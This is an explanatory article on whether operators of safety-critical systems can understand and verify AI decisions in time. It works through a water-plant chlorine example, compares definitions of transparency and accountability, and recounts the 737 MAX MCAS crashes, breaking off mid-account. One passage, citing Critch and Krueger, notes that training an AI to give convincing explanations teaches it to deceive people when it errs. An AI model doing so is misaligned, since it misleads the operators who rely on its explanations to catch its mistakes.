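# Transparency of AI decisions to the operators of safety-critical systems

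## What it takes for an operator to understand and verify an AI decision

AI systems now advise or act in safety-critical work, where a failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. They flag bleeding on head scans, plan missions for uninhabited vehicles and drive cars. A common safeguard is a person who watches the AI at work and can override it or shut it off. How much protection that person adds depends partly on what they can find out about the AI's decisions before it is too late to change them. Researchers call this the problem of transparency. Earlier researchers studied it in autopilots, reactor controls and other automation, and machine learning has made it harder because even a model's designers may not know how it arrives at its outputs.

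As a working definition, an AI decision is transparent to an operator when the operator can understand how the system reached it and verify whether it is right, in the time available to act. An operator may be able to do one without the other. They may follow every step of the reasoning behind a decision but be unable to tell that it is wrong, or confirm that a decision is right without knowing how the system reached it. Transparency in this sense depends on the particular operator and the deadline. Interpretability, by contrast, concerns how far anyone at all can follow a model's workings, and accountability concerns who must answer for the decision.

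### Seeing into and seeing through

"Transparent" can mean open to inspection, like a set of financial accounts, or unnoticed in use, like a window pane. *Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, finds both meanings in writing about AI and names them separately. Reflective transparency means being able to see a system's workings and the processes behind its decisions. Transparency-in-use means that a practised user can attend to the task without noticing the tool, as a carpenter does with a hammer. Each can occur without the other. A technician may understand a broken machine perfectly while giving it their full attention, and people may use a device without thinking about it even though its inner workings are impenetrable.

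In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out that the ambiguity of "transparency" is a practical hazard for engineers. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the word for automation that operators can see into, while designers of computer networks and remote-control systems use it for technology that users see through without noticing. Two teams could therefore agree on "transparent" controls for a reactor and build opposite things. One might display the automation's inner workings, and the other might hide the automation so that the crew can attend to something else. Skraaning and colleagues prefer to call the first meaning "apparency", a term from 1978.

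The working definition of transparency is that the operator can see into the AI's decision. The other sense of transparency, being able to see through something without noticing it, still applies to the instruments, because an operator who has to puzzle over the display has less time left for the decision it shows.

Two earlier definitions of transparency recur in the human-factors literature, and neither mentions verification. Endsley, Bolte and Jones (2003) defined it as "the understandability and predictability of the system". The second definition, "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system", comes from the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of people and AI working together in military operations. That report used the 2003 definition for transparency as a whole and the second only for one of its two components, display transparency. The other component,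 explainability, covers the reasons for earlier actions or recommendations. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment with uninhabited vehicles, cites the second definition as if it applied to automation transparency in general.

Being able to predict a system's behavior helps an operator judge its decisions. For example, an operator who knows that a system misjudges fog can discount its advice on foggy days. But an operator can predict a decision without knowing whether it is right, just as someone can predict that a garden sprinkler on a timer will run at its set time, even if it is raining and the lawn doesn't need water.

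### The operator and the decision

The operator is the person who supervises or uses an AI system while it works and who can act on, override or stop its decisions. (EU law gives the word a different meaning.) Other people also oversee AI systems, but at a slower pace. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient from a designer who monitors the model's accuracy over many patients and retrains it, and from a compliance officer who enforces the rules. Only the radiologist is an operator. The designer may need much more insight into the model, but has weeks to get it.

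Gaube and colleagues note that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) has a longer list of requirements, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) spells out: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it), self-control (the overseer is not exhausted or drunk, for instance) and fitting intentions (the overseer wants to do the job properly). Transparency contributes to epistemic access, but it doesn't give an operator the means to intervene, such as a stop button.

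*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, counts any occasion on which automation makes a suggestion or carries one out as a decision. This includes advice that waits for the operator's consent and action that goes ahead unless the operator steps in. It seems right to include silence too, because when an alarm stays quiet, the system has in effect decided that nothing is wrong, and an operator who takes no precautions is relying on that decision.

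### Understanding: situation awareness and the SAT model

An operator understands a decision if they can say what the system is doing, why, and what will happen next. These three parts correspond to situation awareness, a standard concept in human factors developed by Mica Endsley. In 1988 she defined it as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) retells Endsley's example of a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft flying close together (perception), works out their aim from their grouping and position (comprehension), and judges how likely they are to attack (projection).

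Chen and colleagues carried this scheme over to the case where part of the surroundings is itself an intelligent agent, meaning software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. Their model, Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency or SAT, sorts what an interface should communicate into three levels:

- **Level 1, goals:** the agent's current state, what it is trying to achieve and what it proposes to do.
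- **Level 2, reasons:** the reasoning behind the proposal, with the constraints, risks and trade-offs that the agent took into account.
- **Level 3, projected outcomes:** what the agent expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the forecast is.

Endsley's levels describe a person's knowledge, while the SAT levels describe the information shown on a screen. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) build on the same scheme in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* and caution that showing information does not guarantee awareness, which also depends on timing, attention and the demands of the task. Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, not the reasons.

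The model has been prominent for a decade, but it is less well established than its popularity might suggest. Skraaning and colleagues judged in 2020 that it would be premature to treat it as verified or validated. Even interfaces from the laboratory that produced the model differed in what they placed at each level, so two experiments on the same level might not have tested the same thing. The three levels still work well enough for describing what a display contains, which is a more modest use than predicting how operators will perform with it.

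A further limit, more important for verification, is that all three levels consist of information the agent supplies about itself. If the agent has misjudged the situation, its reasons and its forecast will both be wrong, but they may still fit each other very well. The National Academies' survey of what transparent systems should show includes a partial remedy from Endsley and Wickens, who recommend displaying the raw data behind the system's assessment so that people can better see its limits and biases.

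### Verification, and the time it takes

Verifying a decision means checking it against evidence to tell whether it is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it makes this checking possible. In the paper's example, an AI reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A person who gets only that answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and quickly see whether it runs through a wall, without knowing how the AI searched. The drawing does not have to be a faithful explanation, which is one that reports what actually produced the answer. A justification that the AI made up afterwards would also work, provided the person can check it.

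Small changes to the task can remove the advantage. If a drawn path hits a wall, the person knows that this path fails but not whether another one exists. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld expect a path to the recommended exit to help very little, because the person would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Drawing a path also doesn't help a person who does not know what counts as a valid one.

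Understanding an AI's reasons can help an operator verify its decision, but the operator cannot count on it. A plausible reason can reassure the operator even though the decision is wrong. The system can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and an operator who notices this may reject the answer. Reasons do sometimes expose a mistake. For example, if an AI that looks for lung cancer highlights a spot outside the lung, the radiologist has grounds for doubt.

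Defining a "right" decision is also difficult. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, the lender should have followed the advice once and ignored it once, though nothing distinguished the two cases beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the lender could expect the AI to do better than the lender would alone. A similar standard seems sensible for operators, under which a decision is right if the evidence obtainable before the deadline supports it, regardless of the outcome.

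The deadline is part of the definition because understanding and checking both take time, and a display that works well in a planning office may be useless in an emergency. The National Academies committee thought that people generally cannot absorb long explanations under high workload. It thought that in fast operations, explanations mainly improve the operator's picture of the system for next time, while the operator relies on the live display for the decision at hand. Some researchers go further and would move most of the explaining into training beforehand or debriefing afterwards. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI that writes and tests software, argues that the time available for a decision must be longer than a competent reviewer needs, and that an organisation should compare the two to check that it is. Some AI systems work so fast, or on so much data, that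 the National Academies committee expects nobody to catch an error before it happens. The operator can then only switch the system off or change its later behaviour. Even with a good display, the individual decisions of such a system are not transparent in the working sense.

### An example: chlorine dosing

Suppose an AI system advises the night operator of a small water plant on how much chlorine to add. Too little leaves germs alive, and too much makes the water unfit to drink. Substances in the river water use up some of the chlorine, and the amount left at the outlet, called the residual, has to stay between 0.5 and 1.0 milligrams per litre. The plant has been adding 2.0 milligrams per litre, of which the water uses up 1.3, leaving a residual of 0.7.

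After heavy rain the AI advises raising the dose to 2.6, and the operator has thirty minutes to decide. An automatic analyser at the outlet shows a residual of only 0.1, and the AI has concluded that mud and leaves in the river now use up 1.9 of the dose. If so, the new dose will bring the residual back to 0.7. But dirt may have clogged the analyser. If it has, and the water has not changed, the true residual is still 0.7 and the new dose would raise it to 1.3, which is over the limit.

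An operator can check the advised chlorine dose by adding it to a jar of untreated water, waiting as long as the water spends in the plant's tank, and measuring the remaining chlorine with a hand-held kit. The test might take twenty minutes. A result of 0.7 would support the advice, and 1.3 would refute it. An operator at the plant can do this, but one working from a control room an hour's drive away has only the analyser to go by, and that same analyser may have given the AI a wrong reading.

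The screen can also be full or bare. A full display shows the goal, the analyser reading, the inference about the river, and the residual the AI expects with and without the change. A bare display shows "2.6" and a button to accept. The two screens and two locations give four states, assuming the operator has no other clues. The table shows these states and how each operator would do on two tests.

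| Operator's situation | State | Questions about the advice | Faulty advice mixed in with sound advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full display, at the plant | Understands and verifies | Answers correctly | Accepts the sound, rejects the faulty |
| Full display, remote | Only understands | Answers correctly | Cannot tell them apart |
| Bare display, at the plant | Only verifies | Cannot say why the dose should rise | Accepts the sound, rejects the faulty |
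| Bare display, remote | Does neither | Cannot say why the dose should rise | Cannot tell them apart |

To test an operator's understanding, a trainer stops a simulation, blanks the screens and asks what the system is trying to do, why it wants more chlorine and what the residual will be in half an hour. Li and colleagues describe an established technique of this kind, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, as a way to measure comprehension and projection. The remote operator with the full display would do equally well on it if dirt had clogged the analyser, because the questions concern the AI's reasoning, which would still be clear.

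To test verification, the trainer has to include some advice that is known to be wrong and keep to the thirty minutes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends testing software reviewers the same way, by planting faults and recording how many they catch. Ordinary records are not enough because an approval that followed a careful check looks the same on file as one given without checking, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes of people who review the work of AI research systems. The deadline matters as much as the faults, because with ten minutes instead of thirty, the jar test would come too late and the operator at the plant could verify no more than the remote operator, even with the same information on the screen.

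Two rates summarise such a test. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. Neither is informative alone. If the advice is right on 90 nights out of 100, an operator who always accepts it makes the right choice on 90 nights and has a perfect hit rate, but a correct rejection rate of zero.

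The corresponding mistakes are misuse, which is accepting wrong advice, and disuse, which is rejecting right advice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined both terms more broadly. They used misuse to mean overreliance on automation, including failure to monitor it, and disuse to mean neglect or underuse of automation, which they traced largely to false alarms. The narrower definitions let an experimenter count cases, but they leave out an error that Chen and colleagues list separately, in which the operator rightly overrules the automation and then makes a new mistake. At the water plant, for example, an operator might see that 2.6 is too much but cut the dose to 1.5, which leaves a residual of 0.2.

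Chen and colleagues expect a transparent interface to reduce both misuse and disuse of the automation, but they do not expect it to increase operators' trust. An operator who learns that the analyser clogs whenever the river floods should trust the advice less during a flood and use the test kit.

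## How transparency differs from interpretability, explainability and accountability

Other people besides the night operator at the water plant might ask about the advised dose of 2.6. The engineer who maintains the AI wants to know how the model works, a customer who tastes chlorine wants to know the reason for the dose, and a regulator wants to know who is responsible if the water goes over the limit. All of them could say that they want transparency, but the term is more useful if it is kept separate from interpretability, explainability and accountability. The same questions can be asked about each concept.

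| Concept | Whose ability or duty? | What is it about? | When does it apply? | How could one test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency of a decision | The operator's ability | How the system reached one decision, and whether it is right | Before the deadline for acting | Question the operator about the advice, and mix faulty advice in with sound, under the real time limit |
| Interpretability | The ability of anyone who studies the model | How the model turns inputs into outputs | At any time | Give the person new inputs and ask them to work out the outputs |
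| Explainability | The ability of the system, or the people behind it, to supply reasons | One particular output | Once there is an output to explain | Change the input that the explanation names, and see whether the output changes accordingly |
| Accountability | The duty of a person or organisation | Their own conduct | Mostly afterwards | Find out who has to answer, to whom, and what could happen to them |

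The test for interpretability is whether a well-informed person can consistently predict what a model will do, following a definition Mittelstadt reports in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. The test for explainability is whether the explanation is faithful. A system that does well on one of these tests may not do well on another, though transparency and explainability overlap.

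### Following the model

Suppose the AI at the water plant is only a formula. It subtracts the analyser's reading from the current dose to estimate how much chlorine the water uses up, then adds the residual it is aiming for:

new dose = 0.7 + (current dose − analyser reading) = 0.7 + (2.0 − 0.1) = 2.6

Anyone who can add and subtract can follow this model. But redoing the sum checks only the arithmetic, not the analyser's reading, so the remote operator can follow the whole model and still be unable to tell good advice from bad. Operators can also not know about a simple mechanism because nobody told them about it, as happened to pilots with MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

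Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, treats transparency as a property of the model, and so would call the formula transparent. Lipton describes three forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third form, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. They can for linear models, but Lipton noted that nobody could guarantee in advance that deep learning would work on a new problem.

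Simulatability depends on a model's size as well as its type. A decision tree ten levels deep can contain 1,023 yes-or-no questions, too many to keep in mind, but any one decision uses only ten of them, which an operator could check. Lipton draws this distinction between the size of a model and the length of one calculation, and concludes that a large decision tree or linear model may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models meant to be interpretable, still uses this scheme and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

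Decomposability can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model may associate flu vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immunity. A person who read only the vaccination weight could draw the wrong conclusion, even though the number is legible. Algorithmic transparency may reassure an engineer who has to retrain the model, but it is little help to an operator with thirty minutes to decide on a dose.

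A decision can be transparent to an operator even when the model is not interpretable. If a neural network with millions of parameters replaced the chlorine formula, the screen could still show which reading led the network to raise the dose and what residual it expected. An operator with a jar and a test kit could then understand the advice and check it without following the network's calculations. This works only if the reasons on the screen are the ones that actually produced the advice.

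### Giving reasons

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) associates explainability with counterfactual dependencies, meaning how a decision would have changed if something else had been different. If the analyser had read 0.7, the chlorine formula would have left the dose at 2.0. This is a good explanation of the recommended dose of 2.6 because it shows the operator that the advice depends entirely on the analyser, but it doesn't show whether the analyser is working.

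A model's output can be explained even when nobody can follow how the model works. Lipton calls such explanations post-hoc and distinguishes them from transparency. One method finds similar past cases, and another fits a simple model that imitates the complex one on inputs close to the case in question. A third, the saliency map, marks the parts of an image that most affect the output.

Explanation methods do not always report what produced the output. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and a second put the strategy into words. Researchers had trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its account could sound plausible whatever the first model was doing. Saliency maps are unstable, since moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. Critch and Krueger argue that explanations should inform people and never try to convince them. Training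 a system to give convincing explanations in effect trains it to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake. An operator who receives such explanations may be worse at catching errors than one who receives none.

A faithful explanation may still arrive too late to help the operator. If the supplier's engineers need until morning to work out why the AI advised 2.6, the output is explainable, but it was not transparent to the operator at the time of the decision.

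Interpretability does not guarantee useful reasons either. If the supplier had labelled the inputs to the chlorine formula only by number, anyone could still do the sum, but the best explanation would be that the dose went up because input 7 went down. Lipton similarly does not count models with anonymous inputs as decomposable.

Transparency and explainability overlap under the working definition because an operator who understands a decision can say why the system made it, so at least one reason must be available. That reason may not be enough for other people. The operator may know that the network raised the dose because the reading fell, and may confirm with a jar test that 2.6 is right, while nobody can say why the network chose 2.6 over 2.5. An engineer trying to improve the network would want to know why, but the operator does not need to.

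### Answering to someone

Accountability is about people and organisations. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or professional tribunal. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European government, but the definition also fits a water company that has to explain excess chlorine to a regulator that can fine it.

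The company must explain its own conduct: why it bought the AI, how it tested it, and why nobody had cleaned the analyser. It can do this without knowing how the model works, so accountability does not guarantee interpretability, explainability or transparency. Accountability also comes mostly after the event, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* stresses, and by then the water has already left the plant. Still, the prospect of questions can affect behaviour beforehand. Bovens observes that officials who expect criticism adjust their policies. Similarly, an operator who expects an inquiry has one more reason to do the jar test.

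People sometimes also use "accountable" as a compliment. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which the official or organisation answers to a forum. A conscientious company that publishes all its dosing records may have the virtue, but it lacks the mechanism if nobody can demand an explanation or impose a penalty.

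Bovens therefore regards transparency as important for accountability but not enough for it, because published information is not necessarily scrutinised by any particular forum. *Transparent to whom* applies the point to software and concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford object more broadly to treating the ability to see a system as the ability to know how it works and govern it. At the water plant, for example, the remote operator may see every figure on the display without knowing whether the analyser is clogged, and a customer who reads the company's records cannot change the dose.

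Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) state in *IEEE P7001*, their account of a draft engineering standard they wrote, that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency. That seems too strong. Bovens describes how courts and inspectors can hold an organisation to account for a collective outcome without working out which official did what. For example, a regulator might need only samples from customers' taps to fine a water company.

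Transparency becomes much more important when a forum wants to divide blame between individuals. Bovens calls this difficulty the problem of many hands. At the water plant, the people involved might include the engineer who trained the model, the manager who bought it, the technician who left the analyser dirty and the operator who pressed the button. A forum could hold the head of the company responsible for everything, or treat every employee as equally guilty, but Bovens thinks it is morally far more adequate to judge each person by their own contribution. To do that fairly, the forum has to know what each person could have found out, which for the operator depends on whether they had the test kit.

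Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, treat understanding, the ability to intervene and traceable responsibility as parts of "meaningful human control", an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. If people can show that they met reasonable duties of control at the critical stage, there is a clear basis for deciding who should answer for a failure. The argument also protects operators, since it would be unreasonable to blame them for missing an error they had no means of detecting.

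### Records that serve both the operator and an inquiry

Logs are the clearest example of one piece of equipment serving several of these purposes. Suppose the water plant keeps a week of analyser readings. If the residual began to drift down three days before the rain, the operator has reason to suspect dirt in the analyser. If it fell sharply just after the rain, a change in the river is more likely. An investigator could use the same readings a month later to work out what happened that night. Mittelstadt uses the word "traceability" for keeping the evidence that an audit will need, and notes that without the right data nobody can compute an explanation afterwards.

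The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe sets levels for the information that accident investigators should be able to get from a robot. Level 1 is a recording of the surroundings before and during an accident, and level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements. Level 3 requires the log to follow an established format and include high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for investigators to visualise the log.

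Level 4 would also be useful to an operator, but only if the reasons appeared on a screen at the time. An operator needs to see the trend of the last few days at a glance, whereas an investigator can spend weeks on the raw data. The investigator should also know what the display showed and how long the operator had to respond, which a log of the robot alone would not contain.

Interpretability can help operators indirectly, by letting someone else find a fault before the system goes into use. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients died less often in the data because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Using the model to decide who needed urgent care could have taken that treatment away from them. A doctor who can read the rule about asthma has reason to question it, but might not if shown only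 a risk score.

Developers and operators usually need different kinds of insight into a model. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance for safety-critical systems, recommends mainly global explanations of the model's overall logic for developers and local explanations of individual decisions for end users. The kind of insight needed also depends on its purpose. In Ward's example, one project may need to explain accidents after they occur, while another cannot tolerate any accident and so needs to predict how the model will behave.

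### Definitions that conflict

These distinctions are harder to apply because people use the words differently. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared seven documents, including the EU AI Act and several standards and guidelines, and found that no two had a completely compatible conception of transparency. Nearly all included explanations of particular outputs, but they differed over what other information people should receive and who should receive it.

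Lipton uses "transparency" for how the model works, which Mittelstadt places under interpretability. Mittelstadt uses "transparency" for how people designed, tested and governed the system. *Transparency of AI Systems*, by Müller, Lazar and Heck, gives a still broader definition from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). It covers information about the system's whole life cycle, from planning to decommissioning, and about its "ecosystem", such as the supply chain and the provider's location. This information should let every stakeholder assess the system for their own purposes.

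The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), links transparency to what happened in the system, explainability to how the system made a decision, and interpretability to why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other government agencies. This guidance recommends NIST's framework but assigns "why" to explainability and "how" to transparency.

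| Source | Transparency is | Neighbouring terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Understanding the mechanism by which a model works | Interpretability covers both transparency and post-hoc explanation |
| Critch and Krueger | Inspecting a system's inner workings | Transparency and explainability together are "sometimes called" interpretability |
| Mittelstadt | Information about design, testing and governance | Interpretability covers the model and its outputs |
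| NIST | An answer to "what happened" | Explainability answers "how", interpretability "why" |
| Müller and colleagues | Information on the whole life cycle and ecosystem, for all stakeholders | The definition names neither explainability nor interpretability |
| Winfield and colleagues | Honest, relevant information about causes, in a form the recipient can use | Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use |
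| CISA | Openness about the development and operation of the whole system | Explainability covers the reasons for individual decisions |

Some of this disagreement is only about labels, but it could cause trouble in a contract. A water company that asked its supplier for "transparency" might get a simpler model, a history of the training data or a user manual, and the supplier could cite a respectable definition for each. None of these would necessarily help the night operator find a clogged analyser. Müller and colleagues complain that people cannot verify the outputs of opaque systems, but their definition requires only information, not evidence that people can use it to verify the outputs.

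The IEEE draft comes closest to offering a test. It grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users of robots, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive simulation. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can describe what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The draft does not define level 5.

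An assessor checks whether each feature is present. This is practical and lets a buyer compare products, but it doesn't assess the person using the equipment. A robot could reach level 4 even if its user accepted every mistake it made. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

### Advice for industrial plants

The guidance from CISA and its partners is closer to the operator's work than most of these documents. It covers operational technology, the programmable equipment that controls physical processes such as water treatment, dams and traffic. Nine agencies from seven countries published it in December 2025. Its idea of transparency as openness about the whole system fits reasonably well with the broad definition used by the BSI, one of the nine agencies.

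The agencies advise operators to request a clear account of the AI's reasoning along with its outputs, so that people can understand and validate them. They also recommend training staff to check outputs against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and the human senses. A worker who touches a machine that the AI has reported as overheating can verify the output without an explanation of it. Such a check is most useful when the AI has not already used the same sensor, which is why the jar test is better than checking the analyser again.

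In their guidance, the agencies encourage plants to explore explanation tools where possible. But they note that these tools are meant to help AI developers understand a model, and they call it an open question whether the tools would be adequate for operational technology. That caution seems justified. A developer can study a model for a week and may be trying to improve it, while an operator has to judge one output before a deadline, so evidence that a tool helps developers is weak evidence that it would help operators.

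The time available varies widely between uses. In the agencies' fictional example, an AI predicts failures of an industrial generator thirty days ahead, leaving maintenance staff plenty of time to inspect the machine. The agencies are more worried about AI that directly controls equipment, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. For these systems they suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points at which a person must intervene. They also say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, partly because these models can produce plausible but false answers.

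Operators need some information about the system as a whole. The agencies also recommend that plants know how many false alarms to expect compared with true ones. Suppose an AI monitors 1,010 pumps, of which 10 are about to fail. It flags 9 of those 10, but also 5 per cent (50) of the 1,000 sound pumps. Only 9 of its 59 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are right. An explanation of a single alarm would not provide this figure, but an operator who knows it will have a flagged pump inspected before replacing it.

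The agencies recommend logging the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of human users and other machines, so that an investigator can later tell whether the AI or a member of staff changed a setting. The agencies also make clear that people remain responsible for safety, however much of the work the AI does.

### Everyone, or the operator

One argument for a broad definition, such as the BSI's, is that an AI system can affect many people. To claim compensation, someone harmed by a system may need to know who supplied it, even if they never saw its display. Information also has to pass along the supply chain. Müller and colleagues point out that when a company builds a product on an existing model, any lack of transparency in that model carries over to the product. The water plant's operator is unlikely to learn that the AI performs badly in floods if the model's supplier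 never told the company that built the product. A definition that isn't tied to a particular technology or user should also need less revision as AI changes, which was one of the BSI's reasons for choosing it.

Müller and colleagues describe some drawbacks of a broad definition of transparency. Details of how a system works or where it fails can help attackers. A supplier can also publish false information or label an opaque product as transparent. They propose asking what information each stakeholder needs for a decision and disclosing only that. For operators, this approach is closer to the narrower definition, because what they need to know depends on the decision at hand and the time left to make it.

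Broad lists of stakeholders can also leave out the operator. The IEEE draft divides its audiences into experts, such as certifiers and investigators, and non-experts, who include end users. Reactor operators and radiologists fit neither group well, because they are experts in their work but often not in AI. Genovesi and colleagues found that the documents they compared widely address "operators", but use the word for the organisation that runs an AI system, here the water company. (The EU AI Act calls that organisation the deployer, and also uses "operator" for manufacturers, importers and distributors.) Even if the company received every document it was entitled to, its operator could still be working an hour's drive from the test kit.

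An operator-centred definition avoids this, and it can be tested directly by giving operators faulty advice and checking whether they catch it within a time limit. But it leaves a lot out. A plant might pass the test because its operators caught every bad dose, while the public learned nothing about how often the AI was wrong. The operators might not learn it either, if each saw only a few cases and the fault showed up across dozens of plants.

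The broad definition therefore seems better suited to laws and purchasing rules, which have to serve many people. These include the legal duties in the EU AI Act and the principles of medical-device regulators, who define transparency by how clearly information reaches its audience. The operator-centred definition is better for deciding whether human supervision will stop a wrong decision. A company that relies on its operators as a safeguard needs to test directly whether they will stop wrong decisions, even if its suppliers have disclosed everything the broad definition requires.

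## The Boeing 737 MAX: a simple mechanism that pilots were not told about

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show that a simple mechanism is of little help to operators who do not know it exists. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was conventional flight-control software, not AI. Engineers could follow its fixed rules from start to finish, but pilots could not, because their manuals did not mention it before the first crash. Before the second, they had a description of the symptoms and a remedy.

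### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model. During design, Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots adjust, or trim, the same stabiliser with switches on the control wheel, so they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

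Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) both describe the original software, in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) and NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It worked as follows:

1. A vane on each side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. On any one flight, MCAS used only one of the two.
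2. MCAS became active if the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully up and the measured angle exceeded a threshold that depended on speed.
3. It then trimmed the nose down, by an amount that depended on the angle and the speed.
4. Once the measured angle fell far enough, it moved the stabiliser back.
5. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

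As long as a vane gave a falsely high angle, MCAS did not undo its own trim input, and it activated again after each correction by the pilots. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. If they corrected less than MCAS had added, the uncorrected trim accumulated.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped any nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this familiar safeguard while MCAS was active because MCAS had to be able to trim against the pilot's pull. Pilots could still disconnect the trim motor with two cutout switches near the thrust levers, but they then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

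### Three flights with the same fault

The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had flown with the fault the evening before, under a different crew.

| | Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left vane compared with right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | About 59° higher |
| Official information for pilots | Nothing about MCAS | Nothing about MCAS | Symptoms and a remedy |
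| Cutout switches | Crew used them and left them off after one retry | No recorded use | Crew used them, then apparently restored power |
| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed, killing 189 | Crashed, killing 157 |

The captain of Lion Air 043 knew that an engineer had just replaced the left vane. At take-off the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on. The captain compared the two pilots' displays, handed control to the first officer and confirmed with a standby instrument that the captain's display was wrong. The stabiliser then moved by itself three times, and the first officer found the column too heavy to hold. The captain treated this as a runaway stabiliser, a fault with its own checklist, and cut power to the trim motor. When the captain restored power a few minutes later, the nose-down trim returned almost at once, so the captain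 cut the power again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

Switching the power off and on let the crew confirm that the automatic trim was wrong without learning what was driving it. That was enough for them to land the aircraft.

This did not protect the next crew. The captain's entry in the maintenance log listed three cockpit warnings but left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. KNKT attributes these omissions to the captain's incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were connected. An engineer in Jakarta flushed part of the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft. The captain also filed a safety report suggesting that the speed trim system, which included MCAS, was "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged the report about two hours after the crash.

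On the cockpit recording of Lion Air 610, the crew do not discuss the earlier fault before take-off. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, followed by messages that the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Two minutes later the flaps were fully up, and the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up and lowered the flaps again. Lowering the flaps kept MCAS off for almost two minutes, although the crew had no way of knowing that. After they raised the flaps again, the stabiliser trimmed nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes.

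The captain countered these movements while the first officer found the checklist for unreliable airspeed and began reading it. The checklist was poorly suited to the fault because it required pilots to compare airspeeds with the aircraft in trim and stable, which MCAS prevented, and to distrust readings that differed by more than 20 knots, when the actual difference was about 15. The first officer also asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the controller's screen showed the altitude the aircraft itself was transmitting, so the answer was not an independent check.

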